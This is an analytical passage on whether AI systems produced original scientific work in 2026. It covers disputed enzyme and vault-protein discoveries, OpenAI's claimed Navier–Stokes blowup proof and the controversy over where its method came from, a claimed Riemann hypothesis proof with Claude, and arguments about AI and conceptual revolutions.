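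This comes closer to noticing, the first act of reframing, than anything in the rating experiments. But people had chosen the family of enzymes and the databases, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, adds that they supplied five example enzymes. An unusual pattern among enzymes the model was told to look for doesn't show that the question was wrong. People could accept the result without giving up an assumption, and nobody yet knows what the enzymes do.

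Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had come across them in 2022, and they appear in a 2023 patent filing that names him as a co-inventor. His team had not published the work, but Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew of it. So the enzymes were not new to science, although Anthropic may not have known about them.

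It is harder to establish whether they were already in Claude's training data. Mestre had used Claude for years and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. His team had also found the RNA genes beside the enzymes in data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic's agents later retrieved. Mestre worries that his material was used to train later models, though he accepts that the overlap could be a coincidence. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

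Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence for independent discovery. The agents' transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats in the sequence itself, and the researchers traced this to signals inside Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, that respond to repeated DNA in general. A model could therefore plausibly find the pattern without having read about it. However, earlier exposure may still have made the agent more likely to stop at this enzyme, and all the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose claim is in dispute. A better test would be to run the search with a model trained only on text from before 2022, if such a model could do the work, or to let outsiders inspect the training data.

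A later biological result from Anthropic raised the question of credit in another form. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) describes a search through 15 billion proteins, with Claude's help, for relatives of the protein that forms vaults. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped structures whose purpose in human cells has been a mystery since 1986. The search found relatives of the protein in bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's researchers managed to purify 15 of these proteins, and seven assembled into vault-like particles.

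Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search results, since earlier work had suggested the same thing. He thought the real advance was the laboratory proof that the particles form. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found it hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money. Anthropic could reduce that doubt by giving a team of biologists the same budget and databases but not Claude.

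## What AI proofs in mathematics show about originality

Mathematics is the best field for testing the view that AI only assists, because a computer can check a proof. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician employed by Anthropic announced solutions to two problems that people had failed to solve for generations. People had posed both problems, however, so the solutions do not show whether AI can pose problems worth solving.

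### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), p the pressure and f any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up friction, pressure and the outside force. A further condition, div u = 0, means the fluid does not compress.

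The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can reach infinite speed at some point in finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't reach infinite speed, so a blowup would show where the equations stop describing them.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute listed four statements for one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. A proof of any one of the four would settle that problem.

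| Version | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Statement to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited space | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | Unlimited space | Smooth force allowed | Some flow breaks down |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Smooth force allowed | Some flow breaks down |

A and C could both be true, because fluids might always flow smoothly with no external force even though a suitable force can make smooth flow break down. OpenAI announced a proof of C that also covers D. That answers the prize question as written, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that by "the Navier–Stokes problem" most people mean the versions without a force, which remain open.

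Allowing a force f makes part of the task trivial, because a mathematician can pick any flow that blows up, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over f. But f usually blows up too, and the prize question requires it to stay smooth. The hard part is designing a flow whose acceleration, pressure and friction grow without limit but cancel so exactly that only a smooth force remains.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have rewritten the proof in a more readable form. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) builds the vortex, which almost satisfies the equation but leaves a term that grows without limit. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) removes that term by adding rapid ripples that carry exactly the momentum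 the vortex lacks. A ripple shaped like cos x averages zero, but its square averages one half, so ripples can carry momentum from place to place without changing the average flow.

Because squares can't be negative, ripples can cancel leftovers only in certain directions. The vortex therefore has to have a leftover that points in one of them. Each round of corrections then leaves a smaller error, until what remains is smooth. If the blowup happens at time t = 1, the top speed grows at least in proportion to

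(1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2)

where δ is a positive number below 1/200. Whenever the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100, this lower limit on the top speed rises slightly more than tenfold.

### What OpenAI supplied and what its agents did

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company got the proof. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August, so they used it to run agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

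Staff gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others, so OpenAI funded searches for both a proof and a counterexample and did not have to choose between them. That choice is one of the biggest a mathematician makes about a problem, because a wrong one can waste years.

Staff also set some easier problems. One was to find a blowup with no outside force in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found one in about 50 hours. This surprised the staff, who concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the large problems. They moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution.

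The company encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights and pass them on. The successful group had received such guidance. It had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $6 million to $10 million, based on what OpenAI charges for its best public model. The resulting manuscript is 166 pages long.

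People therefore chose the problem, decided where to concentrate the agents and arranged for ideas to pass between groups. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person supplied any step of the mathematics, but the European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Codex helped sort the ideas, so it is also unclear how much of the judgement about them was human. OpenAI could find out how much the guidance mattered by running the agents again without it, but it may not want to because each attempt would cost several million dollars.

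### The dispute over where the approach came from

The idea of using an outside force to make the equations break down came from Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose doctoral work he supervised. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most specialists were using computer simulations to look for blowups. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead built solutions by hand from infinitely many layers, each harmless alone, that together produce a blowup. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but adding up the layers made the force too rough to meet the prize conditions.

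About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge began trying to extend the method to smooth forces, using Claude and Codex. Alpöge works for Anthropic but took part privately. Progress was slow until mid-August 2026, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August and announced it late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. They also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity.

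Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew what method he and Alpöge were using. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, he heard through Alpöge on 3 September that the company had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. The word "forced" alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. He and Alpöge had also been putting all their drafts into Codex. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, he says he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer.

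OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, or that anyone looked up user data to solve the problem. It says it cannot rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

The choice of a forced version is weaker evidence than Buckmaster suggests. Two of the four official versions allow a force, OpenAI says it tried all four, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work where an agent could find it. But all this rests on OpenAI's own account. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the final proof follows a method similar to the pair's, and that OpenAI developed it after the news, by Buckmaster's account, had reached the company. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the agents had solved their Euler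 problem by totally different means. If so, the system could find blowups without the pair's drafts, but that doesn't show it found this one without them.

Nobody disputes that the rumour helped OpenAI. It gave the company reason to think that a Millennium problem was within reach, much as José Penadés already knew that his question had an answer when he put it to Co-Scientist. The rumour was wrong about Navier–Stokes, which the pair had not solved, but the company still spent the money because of it.

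OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used. The prompts would show what staff told the agents, but not what the model had learned in training, so settling the dispute would also require outsiders to inspect the training data. A lawsuit might not help much. Im (2026), in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, explains that copyright protects the wording of a draft but not its ideas, and that a claim of trade secret theft could fail if a court decides that researchers give up secrecy when they enter their work into an AI system.

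### A new method or a known one

People had already found the general strategy, whoever is right about the drafts. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. They did something close to reframing. They kept the same question but saw that the force, which Scientific American calls an often-overlooked piece of the problem, might be enough to make the equations break down.

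Other specialists also thought a solution was near. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The agents therefore had less work left to do than 90 years without a solution would suggest.

Still, the agents did more than finish somebody else's calculation. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's constructions, and in those of Buckmaster and Alpöge, each new layer is finer than the last and grows with the help of the flow already built. In OpenAI's, as Lei and Ren explain, the vortex is made to blow up from the start, and ripples supply the momentum it lacks. Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi had already used ripples for such a purpose to construct unusual solutions of the Euler equations, as part of a technique called convex integration. But in OpenAI's construction, the motion of the vortex controls the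 ripples, stretching them so that they grow before viscosity damps them.

By this comparison, the agents combined known techniques in a way that no earlier construction had, which is a substantial new idea within an existing framing. Lei and Ren call the result "a major advance", but their comparison is the judgement of two specialists, written within three months of the proof, and others may later see more or less novelty in it.

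The Euler solution may be better evidence of originality. Unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's result, the agents' solution did not need a force, so it is less likely to have come from the pair's drafts. If the proof is correct and specialists find no close precedent, it would be hard to say the agents followed someone else's plan.

The best sign of an original method is that other people go on to use it, and three months is a short time for that. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, studied whether OpenAI's construction could work with a better-behaved force, one that, like zero force, is given near every point by a convergent power series. The flow around the centre of OpenAI's vortex is symmetrical about its axis, and with such a force the whole surrounding flow would have to share that symmetry. They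 proved that a symmetrical flow growing at the vortex's rate never blows up. Turning the force off near the centre of the vortex would therefore prevent the blowup, so versions A and B need another idea. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol do not claim to have verified OpenAI's proof.

Another paper, *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), applies the construction's coordinates to a different flow. So mathematicians are already learning from the construction and reusing part of it. But they have mainly studied the construction itself, and it would count for more if somebody used its method to solve another open problem.

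### What Lean can check

A proof written in Lean spells out every step so that a computer can confirm that it follows from the earlier ones. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR in September that OpenAI's Lean code ran as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct.

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly limits the statement to numbers below 100. Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement, but the original problem would remain unsolved. Finding such a mistake requires reading the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

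The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet certified the proof. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after the proof, said the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, says only that it is following how people's understanding develops, and defends the institute's slow evaluation.

Under the Clay Institute's rules, reported in Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and at least two years must then pass, so the institute cannot award the prize before the autumn of 2028. It must also find that mathematicians generally accept the solution. It may share the prize with people whose earlier insights were crucial, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could receive part of it, although OpenAI says it will not claim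 the prize.

Lean also helps explain why AI has advanced so far in mathematics. It accepts almost no invalid proofs, so a company can make thousands of attempts and still offer readers one result they can trust. No program can check in the same way whether a question is worth asking.

### An Erdős problem and 722 manuscripts

Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model had solved an 80-year-old problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and *Scientific American*, where Howlett writes, reported that mathematicians were amazed. The problem's age is weak evidence of its difficulty, because Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and mathematicians have worked hard on some and barely looked at others. Erdős supplied the question, so any originality would be in the model's solution. To judge that, specialists would have to ask whether known techniques would have been enough for anyone who tried them,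 and whether the argument has since helped with other problems.

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts containing results from an internal model. David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, writes in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* that some, if correct, would be impressive enough to earn a Fields Medal. He adds that OpenAI has already retracted some because of mistakes. Some results have been checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. For the rest, readers have only the model's argument, which Manderscheid says people mostly can't understand.

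The number 722 doesn't show how reliable the model is, because a success rate also depends on how many problems it attempted and how many manuscripts turn out to be wrong. The release is evidence that an AI system can produce research mathematics in bulk, but originality has to be judged one paper at a time. A collection of this size could contain a method that changes a field, though specialists may take years to notice it.

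### The Riemann claim

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It implies a limit on how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x of at least 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

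√x × ln x / (8π)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For x = one trillion this gives 1,000,000 × 27.6 / 25.1, or about 1.1 million, when the true number of primes is about 37.6 billion. The actual error at one trillion is only about 38,000. The value of a proof is that the limit would also hold for numbers far too large for any computer to check. Alpöge says that the method proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis too. This is a broader statement that mathematicians have assumed in a large number of other theorems, all of which would then be proved.

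He published a four-page note and the Lean code but no written proof. A machine-generated draft had passed 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The code has about 175,000 files, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

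Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the check on his own computer and, by the next day, had seen successful checks by at least three other mathematicians. This is good evidence that the code runs, but experts must also confirm that it states Riemann's hypothesis correctly and adds no hidden assumption. In its December update, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expected that reaching human understanding would be arduous. Until that work is done, the result is a claim with strong support.

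The approach builds on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. His method limits how many solutions certain equations can have in a finite number system. The mathematician constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero many times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times at each of N solutions, then

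N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated 50 times at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions. Stepanov used derivatives to show that the zeros repeat, but this doesn't work for the whole numbers, so a similar proof there needs a substitute for the repeated zeros.

Alpöge says the substitute is a long chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn one kind of mathematical function into another. Accounts of his note differ on who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times reports that he found it and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) says Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the chain. If Claude supplied it, Claude had the central new idea; otherwise, it solved a hard problem within Alpöge's idea. Alpöge admits he isn't yet an expert in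 the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

The approach may have changed along the way. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said it was working on the hypothesis with Claude but did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. The timeline in Alpöge's note begins on 6 October with a reference to Stepanov and ends on 16 November. A person or an AI system had evidently decided to try a different approach. A full record of the conversations between August and October would be among the most useful evidence on whether Claude can notice that an approach is failing and propose a better one.

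If the proof holds up, it would be stronger evidence of originality than the Navier–Stokes case, because few people had seen any clear path to a solution. According to International Business Times, the Chilean mathematician Hector Pasten told *Scientific American* that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Nobody has yet read the proof, so nobody can use it that way. For now, Claude may have produced a very important method that nobody, including Alpöge, can describe.

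### Solving problems and building theories

The common view that AI amplifies work inside a given frame fits these cases only if the frame can be extremely wide. The Clay Institute's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem did not specify which techniques to try, or even whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. Mathematicians would normally call most of the remaining work creative. Anyone who counts the bare statement of a problem as the frame concedes that AI might do nearly all the research that follows.

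Many mathematicians would reply that research also means building theories, and the history of the Riemann hypothesis shows how that differs from proving a result. In the 1940s André Weil proved the analogous statement for curves over finite number systems, and he rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry to do it. Other mathematicians then extended his ideas and used them on problems unrelated to primes. Stepanov later proved a case of the same result with almost no new theory, and Alpöge's claimed proof descends from his. Lean would accept either Weil's proof or Stepanov's, so a checked proof is no evidence that anybody has built a theory.

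Manderscheid thinks AI falls short at coming up with the right questions. His example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. He believes current models could have sped up its invention but would not have identified which questions to pursue. This is an experienced mathematician's untested opinion. Researchers could test it with a historical-cutoff model, trained only on text from before the mid-2000s, if the model were good enough at mathematics.

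Alpöge's description of Claude supports the opposite view. He wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me", and he expects one of its steps to astonish other mathematicians. He knows the work better than anyone else, but his employer sells Claude and had listed its shares on the stock market the day before. Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University, for whom the report by Eisenstadt and Metz mentions no such connection, thought there was a good chance that the proof was valid and that this would be a big deal for AI. His assessment concerns AI's ability to solve problems and doesn't address who chose the direction.

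Solving and posing problems also partly overlap, because anyone who works on a long proof has to invent smaller questions on the way. OpenAI's agents needed a precise condition for when ripples can cancel the vortex's leftover, and they had to design a vortex that met it. The official problem mentions neither. The agents therefore posed problems, but each one served a goal that people had set. They could use that goal to judge which smaller questions were worth asking, whereas a mathematician who starts a new field has no such guide.

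No AI system in the 2026 cases posed a problem or built a theory that other mathematicians then took up. The companies asked their systems to solve famous problems, so this is weak evidence that the systems couldn't have done either. To test whether they can, mathematicians could publish conjectures from people and AI systems without naming the source and see, after some years, which had led to the most further work.

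## Whether AI could bring about a conceptual revolution

In the mathematics cases of 2026, people set the goal before any AI system started work. Nobody can set the goal of a conceptual revolution in advance, because a revolution changes what a field is trying to explain. Some researchers argue that language models can't bring one about because of how they work. Others have begun to train models only on old texts, hoping to learn whether they could reach a discovery made after those texts were written.

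### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that a current language model that knew what Einstein knew could not have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He tested no model, and bases his argument on the history of the theory and the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference.

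| Inference | From | To | At the coffee-machine firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | A result | Rentals don't count as sales, and 2,000 customers rented instead of buying, so sales are 2,000 lower |
| Induction | Cases and results | A rule | Whenever more customers rented, sales fell, so rentals reduce sales |
| Abduction | A rule and a surprising result | A case that explains it | Rentals don't count as sales, and sales are 2,000 lower, so perhaps 2,000 customers rented |

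Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. The abduction in the table could be wrong, since a rival might have taken the 2,000 customers. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain a surprise as abduction, and a revolution needs this kind. His argument has four premises.

1. A new theory needs a jump from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions from which the rest of the theory follows.
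2. Language models can do induction and deduction but not abduction, and the jump is an abduction.
3. When Einstein developed general relativity, almost no data showed an error in the old theory, so induction can't explain how he found it.
4. Einstein made the jump by imagining physical sensations, which a language model doesn't have.

Zahavy takes the first premise from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and he went on to treat gravity and acceleration as locally indistinguishable. This is the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that nobody could have deduced it, because the theory starts from it. But the starting point of a finished theory can still be the last of many small steps for the person who finds it. In Newton's physics, a falling body obeys

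m₁ × a = m₂ × g

where m₁ is how strongly the body resists acceleration, m₂ is how strongly gravity pulls on it, a is its acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. If m₁ and m₂ are equal, they cancel and all bodies fall alike. Loránd Eötvös had confirmed that they are equal to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory gave no reason why they should be. A system that searched physics for unexplained coincidences would probably have found this one, which would have left a much shorter jump.

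The second premise is doubtful for ordinary abduction. A model that suggests why a program is crashing is reasoning from a surprising result to a possible case. Zahavy also cites ARC, a set of puzzles that require guessing a hidden rule from two to five examples, and current models solve many of them. He replies that the puzzles capture the logical leap but not the physical sensation behind Einstein's. His reply makes the second premise depend on the fourth.

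On the third premise, Zahavy is right that the data gave little reason to doubt Newton. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turned faster than Newton's theory predicted, but only by 43 arcseconds (about 0.012 of a degree) per century, and astronomers attributed the difference to an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and it might well have explained the remainder the same way.

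Besides a wrong prediction, a contradiction with another theory can be a sign that a theory has a problem. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but under special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, nothing can travel faster than light. That conflict was visible on paper. Zahavy accepts that an AI might flag such a contradiction much as it finds a bug in code, though he adds that finding an error is different from knowing how to fix it. He also thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even have avoided a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak.

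Data also mattered more at the end than at the beginning. The 1913 version of the theory failed to explain Mercury's orbit, which was one reason Einstein gave it up. The final equations turn the orbit, on each trip round the Sun, by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and Mercury makes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. An anomaly too small to make physicists look for a new theory therefore helped Einstein choose between two versions of one.

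In the fourth and most distinctive premise, Zahavy argues that Einstein relied on the remembered sensation of weight in his thought experiment about gravity, while a language model handles the words of physics without access to what they refer to. Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of an object, the floor rushes up to meet it, and to him this looks and feels exactly like gravity. Yet everyone has felt weight, and for centuries nobody drew Einstein's conclusion, so the sensation was certainly not enough. It may not have been necessary either, since many people have described falling in print and the reasoning about the box uses only facts that anyone can write down. Zahavy also extends the premise to strong beliefs, such as Kepler's conviction that the Sun must be central. This leaves the premise with little to do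 with having a body, and a developer could give a model such a belief in a sentence.

Even if all four premises hold for Einstein, they describe how one person reached one theory. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump, but that would follow only if Einstein's way were the only way to make it. He limits this conclusion to language models and suggests that systems able to act inside a simulated physical world and observe the results might eventually make such jumps.

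### Believing against the data

The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg think innovators differ from language models because they hold beliefs that the existing data don't support and then act to produce new data. A language model's output, in their view, follows its data, which come from the past. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Around 1900, many scientists doubted that it was practical, and the glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had died after a crash in 1896. Wilbur and Orville Wright had a theory of which problems they needed to solve, such as lift and steering, and built a wind tunnel to get measurements that nobody had.

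The evidence was less one-sided than this suggests, since birds fly and Lilienthal had made many successful glides. Many people have also held beliefs against the data and been wrong, such as those who tried to build perpetual motion machines. The willingness to hold such beliefs is therefore useful only to someone who can tell which ones deserve it.

A model can also predict that a project will probably fail and still recommend it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives the Wrights a 2% chance of success, and that the attempt costs $1,000 but success would be worth $1 million. The attempt is worth $20,000 on average, so the model should recommend it, and can do so without contradicting the data. The argument is stronger for the earlier step of thinking of the wind tunnel.

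*Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, concludes that scientific breakthroughs are currently out of reach for language models because of how they are trained and how they generate text. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever appears often in its data. When the model writes, software usually picks each next fragment from the few most likely options. Unusual combinations of words, which might express new ideas, therefore rarely appear.

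Favoring likely words doesn't necessarily keep a model from reaching unlikely ideas. If a model takes 20 steps that each have a probability of 80%, the exact sequence has a probability of only about 1% (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012), even though each step was likely. A train of thought can reach a rare idea in the same way. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are also hard to explain as the most common text to write next. The experiments on research ideas did find that models tend toward familiar ones, but developers can partly counteract this tendency.

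Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that training does not reward AI models for questioning accepted ideas. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), he responded to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf distinguishes good students, who answer other people's questions, from the few scientists who question what they have learned. He expects "a country of yes-men on servers", as quoted by VentureBeat, because developers train and test models as if they were students. He told Fortune (2025) that mastering Go is impressive but that inventing such a game is harder.

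People set the questions in the most impressive examples since then, which fits one part of Wolf's description. He deserves some credit, since he wrote before most of them. But his explanation implies that developers could change the result by rewarding something else. His comparison with Go also sets a standard that almost no person meets. Rewarding a model for inventing a good game is difficult because players may need years to tell whether the game is good.

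### A missing ability or a missing process

A common reply to all these arguments is that models have the ability but lack the process. Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years. He kept notebooks, discussed his ideas with friends, published a wrong version and went back to an approach he had abandoned. A model that answers a question in ten minutes and keeps no memory of it has done nothing comparable. The same model might do much better with a lasting memory, a long time to reflect and many attempts.

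In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) support part of this reply. They see no fundamental limit on AI creativity. In their view, a system that can search widely enough can easily produce new ideas. One of their examples is that Fable, an Anthropic model, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when one polynomial transformation can undo another. Mathematicians at first found the construction hard to understand, but later worked out its geometry and generalised it.

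Shalyt and colleagues think AI falls short partly because of process and partly because of ability. Physicists who made great discoveries often stayed with an unpopular idea for years, whereas developers train models to move towards the consensus. A developer could address that with memory and different instructions. Models also lack the ability to judge which new ideas are worth pursuing. Scientists seldom write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from, and a longer process doesn't automatically supply it. More attempts help little if nobody can recognise the good idea, as the made-up example of the judge and the thousand ideas showed.

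Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. They find examples of AI discovering solutions and laws but, as of July 2026, no successful new framework or principle. They also worry that AI in physics is moving away from theory. Early programs such as BACON looked for explicit equations, while prominent recent systems predict the weather or the shape of a protein without giving an equation. If such a system makes a mistake, developers retrain it, and nobody has to give up an assumption. This trend reflects what people chose to build, so it is weak evidence about what AI could do.

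Some evidence suggests that a process can find research questions even without a capable model. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a pilot study in astronomy in which a search program containing no language model looked for tensions in the evidence available before a chosen date. At every date tested, the program found questions that later research took up, and it did better than a language model working alone at finding questions that later research resolved. The comparison covered one family of models, one way of prompting and one field, and the paper does not claim that language models can't originate questions. Questions that astronomers later took up are usually ordinary ones, so the result is little evidence about conceptual revolutions.

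To test the reply directly, researchers could give one model the same open problem twice, once for an hour and once for several months with a memory of its failed attempts. If only the longer run produced a better framing, the model would have been missing the process. If the longer run produced only more versions of the old framing, Zahavy and Wolf would have a stronger case.

### The Einstein test

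It could take half a century to see whether an AI's theory becomes a paradigm, so several researchers have proposed testing AI on past scientific revolutions. The best-known proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

A test of whether a model could make the jump itself would need a library that ends in 1906, because Einstein thought of the equivalence principle in 1907 and published it soon after. A model with a complete library up to 1911 would start with the idea that Zahavy considers the jump. The remaining work was still very hard, but much of it was the kind of mathematical search that Zahavy thinks a current model could do.

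Five researchers published a fuller version in May 2026 under the name "Einstein test". The developers submit their system's design and training method. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, and assembles what people knew before it. The system may train on this material but on nothing later. Testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time. If the system asks for an experiment that people could have carried out then, a team of assistants supplies the result. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it. By that standard, Lorentz's theory might pass a test based on Einstein's because it shared the same equations, even though it kept the ether.

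*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran a milder test, using 17,000 examples from eight fields. In each example, a model reads the earlier papers that a later paper built on and predicts the later paper's main insight. The researchers then trained a small model to do this better. Another model, trained to predict which abstracts would earn more citations, rated the trained model's insights above those of the untrained version in 68% of comparisons. But choosing which earlier papers to combine is often the creative part, and the experimenters had already done that.

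### Models trained only on old texts

The Einstein test isn't a fair test of a current model, because the model has been trained on text about Einstein. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much such prior knowledge can affect results. A model with 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, had to pick the reinterpretation from two rival explanations. One of the five pairs was Einstein's account of moving bodies and Lorentz's, and two were invented. With the real names, the model was right 87% of the time. When the experimenters replaced every name but kept the statistics, it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. It still got the Einstein case right every time, perhaps because it recognised the case without the names.

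Several groups have therefore trained historical-cutoff models from scratch. Michael Hla built GPT-1900 and later GPT-1905, whose training text covers Lorentz's work on electrons but should contain nothing about special relativity. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present Talkie-1930, the largest such model they know of. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM and compares it with the others.

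| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | Talkie-1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of text | 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
| Parameters | 3.3 billion | 7.2 billion | 13 billion |
| Fragments of training text | about 22 billion | 54 billion | 260 billion |
| Harder school science questions answered correctly | 24% | 28% | 36% |
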